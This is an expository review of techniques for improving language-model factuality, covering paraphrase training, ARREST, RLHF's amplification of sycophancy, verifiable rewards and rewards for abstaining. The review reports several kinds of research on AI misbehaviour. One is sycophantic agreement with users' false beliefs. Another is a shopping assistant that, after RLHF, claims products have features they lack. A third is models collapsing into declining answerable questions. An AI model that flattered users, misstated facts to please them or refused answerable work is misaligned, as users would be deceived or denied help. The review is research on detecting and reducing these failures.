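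Training on reworded questions makes models more consistent. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their paraphrases and then tested it with eight rewordings of each question, keeping only the equivalent ones. On SimpleQuestions, the share of questions it answered correctly under every wording rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, and its average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 26.4%. The share it answered correctly under at least one wording fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model mostly became more reliable on facts it could already produce, and the fall in the last figure supports this. But they compared the fine-tuned model with the untuned one, so practice with this type of question may account for some of the improvement.

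Faghih and colleagues tried having the model paraphrase the question before answering, which needs no training. They report an improvement in six of seven models because each answered more SimpleQA questions correctly. But several of the models also stopped declining to answer and gave many more wrong answers. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of all questions, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its factual accuracy (right answers as a share of right and wrong ones) therefore fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4o, the one model that didn't answer more questions correctly, rose in factual accuracy from 45% to 49% because it declined more often. Factual accuracy fell in four of the seven models.

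### ARREST: adversarial methods aimed at factual errors

*ARREST* (Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues, 2026) uses an adversarial method to make models more truthful, which seems to contradict the "none" in the table. The method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and adds a small network that edits the model's internal vectors while the model runs.

The researchers first run the model on questions as usual and record its internal vectors. They then repeat the run with the correct answer included in the prompt and record those vectors as targets. A simple classifier shows at which layer the two sets differ most. At that layer, they train a generator to edit the ordinary vectors and a critic to distinguish the edited vectors from the targets. The generator's loss is lower when the critic mistakes an edited vector for a target, and a second term penalises distance from the target vector.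 When the model is in use, the generator edits the vectors before the answer appears, without access to the correct answer.

| Model | TruthfulQA, before | TruthfulQA, with ARREST | TriviaQA, before | TriviaQA, with ARREST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.8% | 47.0% | 12.6% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.0% | 26.9% | 10.1% | 49.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 24.1% | 40.4% | 15.0% | 35.6% |

These are large improvements, but the models are small and started from a very low level. Dasgupta and colleagues scored each answer by its similarity to a reference answer, which is a rough substitute for checking whether the answer is true. ARREST did better than the five rival methods in most comparisons, but two of them did slightly better on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B. One of those two simply has the model reflect on its own answer.

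ARREST does not refute the table's entry, because the two use "adversarial" differently. Raza and colleagues describe training on altered inputs, whereas ARREST leaves the questions unchanged and sets two networks against each other. Its information about truth comes from the correct answers in the target prompts. If those answers were false, the same training would steer the model towards falsehoods, and Dasgupta and colleagues warn that others could use such methods to induce undesirable behaviour. ARREST does rule out the broader reading of the table that no adversarial method can carry a factuality signal.

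The labels also took the most work to produce. For safety, Dasgupta and colleagues trained one version of ARREST on both good and bad examples. For factual errors, they left out the bad examples because producing them would have required exhaustive fact-checking.

### What certified robustness proves

Mądry and colleagues point out that their objective comes with a guarantee: if the loss is small for every allowed change, no allowed change can fool the model. In practice the inner search tries only some of the changes, and they acknowledge that it could miss an isolated bad one. Their 89% and 46% are therefore measured rates. Certified robustness requires a proof that covers the whole set. If f(x) is the model's output for input x, the proof shows that

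f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ in S.

Unlike the training objective, this statement does not include the correct answer, y, so a model that always answered "1943" would satisfy it for any set of changes.

For a short question and a small set of variations, the proof can consist of checking every version. "What is the capital of Iran?" has 22 letters, and replacing up to two of them with other letters gives 144,926 versions, counting the original. A developer could run a model on all of them, with randomness switched off, and confirm that it always answers "Tehran". But one of those versions is "What is the capital of Iraq?", so the certificate would also prove that the model gets at least one question wrong.

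The allowed set should therefore contain only changes that preserve the meaning, but nobody has defined that set exactly. Faghih and colleagues had people judge about 1,250 of their paraphrase pairs, all of which had passed the automatic checks, and agreement was between 92% and 98% depending on the dataset. That is enough for an experiment but not for a proof about every paraphrase. A limit on changes to internal vectors is exact, but it may leave out ordinary paraphrases and include vectors that no sentence would produce.

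A certificate is more useful when someone has already checked the original answer. If "Tehran" is correct and every change in the set preserves the question's meaning, the proof shows that the model answers every version in the set correctly. The proof covers only that question, and the developer still needs another source to verify the original answer.

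## Training on human preferences: when raters' choices favour truth and when they do not

Adversarial training can make a model give the same answer to many wordings of a question, but something else has to supply the right answer. In RLHF, that answer has to come from the raters' choices, and training can reinforce whatever the raters prefer, whether or not it is true.

### From paired answers to a trained model

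*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still treats this procedure as standard.

About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking contains a choice for every pair of answers, so ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons.

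The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, turns these choices into scores. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring y to another answer y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, and a gap of 1 means 73%. The reward model is a language model that outputs a number instead of text. Its training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

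−ln σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer)).

If a share p of raters choose the first of two answers, this loss is lowest when the first answer's reward minus the second's equals ln(p / (1 − p)).

In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀).

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the new one, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The penalty discourages the model from drifting towards odd answers that the reward model overrates. β is the optimisation strength. With a larger β, the model will move further for the same reward. Ouyang and colleagues use β for the size of the penalty, which is the inverse of β here.

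This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, r, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The formula has no term for truth, so truth can affect the result only through r.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. It learns from the same choices, so it has no better information about truth.

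### How a small majority grows

Suppose a model asked when Marie Curie died answers "1934" (the correct year) 70% of the time and "1943" the other 30%. When raters see the two answers side by side, 60% choose "1934". The reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With an optimisation strength of 2, training multiplies the odds of the true answer by e^(2 × 0.41), which is 2.25. The odds rise from 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 to 5.25, so the model is now right 84% of the time. If only 45% of raters choose "1934", the gap is −0.20 and accuracy falls from 70% to 61%.

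| Raters who choose the true answer | Reward gap | Accuracy before | After, strength 2 | After, strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 70% | 84% | 99% |
| 50% | 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 70% | 61% | 24% |

Strong optimisation acts much like a majority vote, so a model can become more accurate than its raters even if only 60% of their choices favour the true answer. For the same reason, a slight majority for the false answer can train a mostly accurate model to give that answer.

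The raters' average accuracy does not determine whether training makes the model more or less accurate. Suppose raters choose the true answer 80% of the time on two thirds of the questions, but only 20% of the time on the remaining third, where a misconception is popular. Their average accuracy is 60%. At strength 2, a model that began at 70% on every question rises to 97% on the first group and falls to 13% on the second, so its overall accuracy falls slightly, from 70% to 69%.

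Real raters also judge much besides truth. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, but that figure covers every reason for preferring an answer. OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness first when it collected the training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. A more recent training recipe, *Rufus-Air* (2026), aims its RLHF stage at "concise, helpful, and harmless" answers and does not list truth among that stage's goals.

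### What people choose

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied why raters preferred one answer to another in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and fitted a statistical model to predict which one the rater had chosen. Other things being equal, raters favoured truthful answers and answers that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of their choices. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

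The choices in HH-RLHF favour truth, if only weakly, which is evidence against DeVilling's (2025) claim that truth "carries no gradient" in RLHF, meaning that it never pushes the model in any direction. In *The Polite Liar*, a philosophical essay, DeVilling argues that this is because raters reward confident fluency and penalise admissions of ignorance. Ouyang and colleagues instead told their contractors to reward epistemic humility, and suspect that this made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. DeVilling's claim is more plausible for questions on which raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one.

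Sharma and colleagues tested such questions with 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 model, preferred a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with the user to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. This may partly reflect a reasonable penalty for curt answers, because the reward model usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake. On the hardest misconceptions, however, it still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Human raters also mostly chose the explained corrections, but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was deliberately severe, because the raters could not look anything up and each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

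Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to judge the user's claim as well as the answers in three datasets of human choices. The figures below are the percentage of pairs of answers in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

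| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | real users | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the usual explanation of sycophancy, that people simply like agreement, is too broad. In many cases people preferred agreement because the user was right. This is only partly reassuring, because with ties excluded the more agreeable answer still won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, and the worked example shows the effect training can have when one kind of answer wins 60% of the time. A reward model might also learn from valid claims that agreement is good in general, and then reward it when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee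 and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the data to test it.

Replacing the human raters with an AI judge does not remove the problem. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, which they had picked as likely to cause trouble. One set of rules rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although the request for rules had not mentioned sycophancy. A small model trained on rules that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, against 36.9% for one trained on rules that emphasised their opposites. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

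### When training amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when optimisation makes sycophancy worse. Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief. Let A be 1 for answers that agree with the belief and 0 for the rest, and let E₀ stand for an average over the starting model's answers. Under the exact solution given earlier, the share of agreeing answers after training is E₀[A e^(βr)] / Z, where Z = E₀[e^(βr)]. Subtracting the original share, E₀[A], gives

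change in agreement = (E₀[A e^(βr)] − E₀[A] E₀[e^(βr)]) / Z = Cov₀(A, e^(βr)) / Z.

Z is always positive, so sycophancy on this prompt rises if and only if agreement and the exponentiated reward have a positive covariance among the starting model's answers. Over a set of prompts, average sycophancy rises if and only if the average of Cov₀ / Z is positive.

The condition is easier to use with the answers in two groups. Let p be the starting share of agreeing answers, m₁ the average of e^(βr) among them, and m₀ the same average among the correcting answers. Then

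change in agreement = p (1 − p) (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

and sycophancy rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If a user wrongly believes that Curie died in 1943 and 55% of raters choose the answer that agrees, the earlier arithmetic applies with the roles reversed: at strength 2, agreement rises from 30% to 39%. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost always corrects the user, so a model that is sure of its facts has little sycophancy to amplify.

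Weak optimisation favours whichever group of answers has the higher average reward. With strong optimisation, a few extreme scores can outweigh the average. Suppose half the starting answers agree with the user, and every correction has a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 95% have a reward of 0, but 5% are unusually persuasive and have a reward of 3. The agreeing answers' average reward is only 0.15, and at strength 1 agreement falls from 50% to 42%. At strength 2 it rises to 74%, because the persuasive answers' high rewards now outweigh the lower average. Rare corrections with very high rewards can likewise turn an initial rise in agreement into a fall. A developer who tests a lightly trained model may therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the effect of further training.

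Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. They suspect that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to choose the answer that repeats it. The +23.4 for invalid claims in Chatbot Arena, where users do this, fits their explanation. The evidence is weak, though, because that figure concerns moral and interpersonal claims, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

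Shapira and colleagues took questions from sets such as TruthfulQA and added a suggested answer from the user, or a challenge such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers received a higher average reward than the correcting ones.

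They then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement earned higher rewards and fell on the others. This follows almost mathematically from using the same reward model to sort the prompts and pick the answers. But it does show that a reward gap measured on one model's answers can predict how selecting by reward affects another's. A separate model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it came from.

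The 30–40% figure is rough. Shapira and colleagues used different instructions to produce the two groups of answers, so the reward models may have scored answers higher for an encouraging style rather than for agreement. In one of their prompt templates, the user also suggests the correct answer, so agreeing would not be sycophantic. Even if the figure is accurate, the reward models scored correction higher on most prompts.

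### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. On prompts with a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer, where

λ = max(0, (1/β) ln(m₁ / m₀)).

In the Curie example, λ is 0.20, equal to the advantage that the raters gave to agreement, and the share of agreeing answers stays at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one, this correction gives the model closest to the ordinary RLHF result. It therefore keeps as much as possible of the training's other effects.

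The penalty does not reduce sycophancy below its starting level, and Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with it. Using it also requires knowing which of the users' beliefs are false, since penalising agreement with true beliefs would do harm. The raters' choices did not reliably supply this information about truth. A developer who has it for many prompts could reward correct answers directly.

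Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, train a model without raters or answer keys. The model answers the same true-or-false question many times, and each time predicts how often "true" will appear among its answers. An answer gets a higher reward if it is more common than predicted. If 60% of the answers are "true" and the predictions were all 50%, a "true" answer scores ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 and a "false" one scores ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. A second term rewards accurate predictions.

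On their benchmark, the share of answers the model changed under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The reward draws out answers the model already tends to give, so it can keep the model from abandoning a correct answer when a user pushes back. It cannot detect when those answers are based on a misconception.

### Does RLHF make models more truthful?

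Ouyang and colleagues reported that human judges found InstructGPT's answers on TruthfulQA more often truthful and informative than GPT-3's, by a small but statistically significant margin. One version of the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. InstructGPT also made up information less often in tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains everything the model needs. The comparison with GPT-3 measures the effect of the whole procedure, including the fine-tuning on the contractors' own answers, so RLHF itself may account for only part of the improvement. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, also record the improvement in an appendix, but extrapolate that even an impossibly large InstructGPT would score only 48%, against 95% for people.

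Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found the opposite. They trained four open models (Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B) on about 100,000 examples from HH-RLHF. Each model learned to imitate the answers raters chose and then went through either reinforcement learning or DPO. Accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average.

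The 25% decline in accuracy that Li and colleagues report is almost certainly a quarter of the starting accuracy rather than 25 percentage points, though they do not say which. They report a 31% improvement on an ethics test where the error rate fell from 56.8% to about 39%, a drop of 17.5 points, or 31% of 56.8. Their 150% increase in bias must also be relative, because the scale runs from 0 to 1. One of their captions calls the decline in accuracy slight. On this reading, a model that started at 40% accuracy would fall to 30%, not 15%.

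Most of the fall came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate each chosen answer, including any mistakes, without using the rejected one. Shapira and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this stage, because it starts with a model that has already finished supervised fine-tuning. The result is therefore better evidence against copying the preferred answers in HH-RLHF than against optimising a reward.

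The scoring also makes the results somewhat less certain. The models had to repeat one of four or five options, and before any fine-tuning Pythia-1.4B did so only 92% of the time. In one sample answer, a model gives the number of the correct option followed by the text of a wrong one.

The two findings are compatible. InstructGPT had up to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained its contractors, asked them to consider truthfulness and had people judge the model's written answers. Li and colleagues used much smaller models, a general-purpose dataset and a multiple-choice test. Neither experiment isolates the effect of RLHF from these other factors.

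Later work has found large losses in truthfulness when people cannot check what they are rewarding. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants that had more product information than the customers, who could see only the price. It compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | Claimed the product had it, after RLHF |
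|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training made the model more accurate when the good news was true. Across all three cases, however, the share of statements that matched the assistant's information fell from 71% to 44%. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These beliefs changed much less than its claims did, so the model had mainly become less honest rather than less well informed.

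In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too sycophantic. According to company accounts cited by Shapira and colleagues, such lapses came from giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

RLHF does not inevitably cause sycophancy, though. When Sharma and colleagues followed the training of Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Selecting answers with Claude 2's reward model reduced two of the three forms they measured. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude 4.6 Opus, on prompts designed to invite inappropriate agreement, and the rates of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. This wide range suggests that the details of training matter a great deal.

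The prompt also affects sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Adding a memory feature to a finished chatbot could therefore make it more sycophantic without further training.

### What RLHF can promise

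If training reaches the optimum of its objective, the average reward on the training prompts cannot be lower than the starting model's. The starting model has a penalty of zero, so any model with a lower average reward would do worse on the objective. This guarantee applies to the reward model's scores, and real training only approximates the optimum.

In the two-answer example, training raises accuracy on a question if and only if more than half the raters choose the true answer and the reward model learns that they did. Most raters will probably choose the true answer when asked for the capital of France. They are much less likely to do so for a drug interaction or an obscure court ruling, unless they are experts or have time to look it up.

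Ouyang and colleagues generally told their contractors to skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise. This makes the remaining choices more reliable but leaves no signal on the skipped subjects. Hiring more raters of the same kind would reduce random error but would not supply the missing signal. If most of them share a misconception, the reward model will learn it more precisely.

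## Rewarding correct answers and admitted ignorance

Preference training fails on questions where raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one. When the correct answer is already known, developers can do without raters by comparing the model's answer with this reference answer and using the result as the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The table by Raza and colleagues has no row for this method. The method's factuality signal is direct, because the answer key contains the year of Marie Curie's death, so "1934" earns more than "1943". The table's entry "indirect" applies to rewards based on preferences, not to reinforcement learning in general.

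### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of marking answers encourages false ones. Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. An answer with probability q of being right scores q on average, so answering is better than declining whenever q is above zero. Under this scoring, a model that knows nothing about a stranger's birthday should still name a date, because it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

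Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates answers from 1 to 10 and may rate an admission of ignorance below a passable answer with invented details. Kalai and colleagues' argument is about tests, but developers use test scores to choose models and training methods, so the marking indirectly encourages models to guess rather than admit ignorance. A developer who uses the same marking scheme as a training reward encourages guessing directly.

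The remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the developer wants the model to have before it answers. The average score for answering is then

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and for t = 0.9 it is 9.

| Chance that the answer is right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, t = 0.5 | Average score, t = 0.9 |
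|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A model that is 60% sure of its answer should give it under the first two schemes and decline under the third. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that giving "I don't know" a credit of t, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive.

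They also propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that the model can adjust to it. They tried this on 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested each model with and without a safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. When the question stated no rule, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered Gemini 3 Pro's share of right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at that share would have rejected the safeguard. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised Gemini 3 Pro's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models showed the same pattern.

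At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. Newer models know more, but a high penalty still lowers their scores sharply. Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67 on AA-Omniscience, which uses a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 9, the same answers would score about −29, although the model might have declined more often if the test had stated that penalty.

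### TruthRL

Training a model to decline can work only if something inside the model distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found such a signal in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how much more strongly each model leaned towards starting an answer than towards starting a phrase such as "I don't know". When they compared an answerable question with an unanswerable one, the lean towards answering was stronger for the answerable question about 81% of the time. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, so they did not fully use the information they had.

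*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5. It used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model answers each question several times. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for that question's answers and less likely if it is below.

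For example, suppose a model answers the Curie question eight times and says "1934" three times, "1943" four times and "I don't know" once. The average reward is (3 − 4)/8, or −0.125. "1934" is 1.125 above the average, "I don't know" is 0.125 above it, and "1943" is 0.875 below it. Training therefore favours the right answer most, and favours declining only because wrong answers outnumbered right ones. If the reward for declining were also −1, training would make both "I don't know" and "1943" less likely.

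Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and used another language model to check the answers. They then tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets (NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue), with and without retrieved documents. The figures below are averages for Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved documents. The last two columns are calculated from the published ones.

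| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% | 41% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | 45% |
| RLHF | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback | 37.0% | 35.4% | 27.6% | 51% |
| TruthRL with a two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
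| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |

R-Tuning uses supervised fine-tuning to train a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it never got right in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback also trains a model to refuse questions it cannot answer.

The comparison with the two-valued reward is the most informative because only the reward differs. When "I don't know" counted as an error, the model almost never said it, as expected from the argument about guessing. The three-valued reward reduced right answers by 7.8 percentage points and wrong answers by 28.9. The additional answers under the two-valued reward were therefore right only about 21% of the time, well below the 50% above which answering earns more on average than "I don't know" under the three-valued reward.

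The three-valued reward had the best net score (right answers minus wrong ones) in 14 of the 16 combinations of model, question set and access to documents. R-Tuning did slightly better in the other two. This measure favours TruthRL because its reward optimises exactly that score, while RLHF optimises something else. The benefit also came with a greater loss of right answers when the model lacked knowledge. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

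After the training, Llama-3.1-8B still answered most questions of an unfamiliar kind. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike anything in CRAG, it declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right. The R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of the same problems, although the original model could solve 83% of them.

### Choosing the reward for "I don't know"

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" earns a, then answering has the higher expected reward when the model's chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2. A developer should therefore be able to make a model more cautious by raising a. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on four-option questions from medical entrance exams. The second column below follows from the formula.

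| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41% |

At a reward of −0.5, neither model ever declined to answer. Declining had no advantage there, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. As the reward rose, Qwen answered fewer questions but more accurately, and the change was fairly smooth. Between the lowest and highest rewards, its right answers fell by about 13 points and its wrong answers by 29, so the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 61% to 82%. Granite became useless at 0.3. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little,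 but Granite's collapse is clear.

On open-ended mathematics questions, Granite had the opposite problem. It never declined after training with a reward of −0.25, because it had almost never said "I don't know" beforehand and reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model sometimes gives. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on examples in which a random 30% of the reference answers were "I don't know". With a reward of −0.5, it then declined 39% of the questions, while its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and its right answers from 46% to 35%.

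A small change in the reward for declining can also greatly change how often a model answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports training separate TruthRL models with five rewards for declining, from −1 to 0. At −1, the models answered nearly every question. At −0.9, they answered far fewer, and raising the reward further made little difference. By the formula, a reward of −0.9 should lead a model to decline only when its answer has less than a 5% chance of being right.

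*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Standard GRPO divides each answer's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers in a group are wrong and the other half are "I don't know", this division gives "I don't know" an advantage of exactly 1, whether its reward is −0.9 or 0. The size of the reward matters only in groups that also contain a right answer, and such groups were rare. *KARL* (2026) adds that a collapse can be permanent because once every answer in a group is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and the model has nothing to learn from.

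He and colleagues removed the division and trained a single model to follow whatever confidence target the prompt states. They report that the models in an earlier attempt, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), did not follow the stated targets. Without the division, the large penalties at high targets would dominate training, so they scaled these penalties down as training went on. Scaling every reward for a given target by the same factor leaves the threshold for answering unchanged. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model went from declining 19% of questions to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

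*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of models that search the web, sets a separate reward for each question. It estimates how often the model gets the question right and gives a smaller reward for declining questions that the model can usually answer. It also adds a penalty if the model starts declining too often.

### Long answers

A biography or a medical explanation contains many claims, so it is rarely just right or wrong. One possible reward is precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true. But a model can raise its precision by leaving out claims it is less sure of. "Marie Curie was a physicist" has a precision of 100%, while a full biography with 18 true claims out of 20 has 90%. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that training for precision tends to produce shorter and less detailed answers.

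A reward for long answers therefore also needs recall, the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes. Suppose a checklist for the biography has 20 facts. The full version covers 15 of them (75% recall), and the single sentence covers one (5%). The harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 82% for the biography and about 10% for the sentence. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) uses a weighted version of this mean to add precision to rewards that count only coverage, because such rewards let a model pad its answers with poor material. Its precision measure counts only claims that are both correct and necessary.

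Someone has to write the checklists. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, had the original model answer each question eight times, split the answers into claims and checked these against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, became the checklist. During training, each checklist item counts as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it:

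recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

An answer may also contain claims that are not on the checklist. Li and colleagues trained a small model on the supported and refuted claims, used it to score the unlisted claims for truthfulness, and added the average score to the reward. The table shows how each part of the reward affected Qwen2.5-14B. Precision and recall come from LongWiki, a test of long answers. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on another test, LongFact.

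| Reward | Precision | Recall | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Both, weighted equally | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone made the claims much more accurate but the answers much less useful. The combined reward improved precision by about 12 points without reducing recall. Its checklist contains only facts that the original model could produce, so the reward does not penalise an answer for omitting an important fact that the model could not produce.

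### Bad keys and weak checkers

As in adversarial training, wrong reference answers train the model towards falsehoods. High penalties make these errors more damaging. At t = 0.9, a model that is always right still scores higher by declining to answer if the checker marks more than 10% of its answers wrong, whereas at t = 0.5 the checker would have to reject more than half of them.

Wei and colleagues saw a similar result when they replaced their language-model checker with a simple rule. The model declined to answer almost every question. It answered 3.6% of questions incorrectly and had a net score of −3.6, so it got none right. The rule probably rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, which made declining the safest choice.

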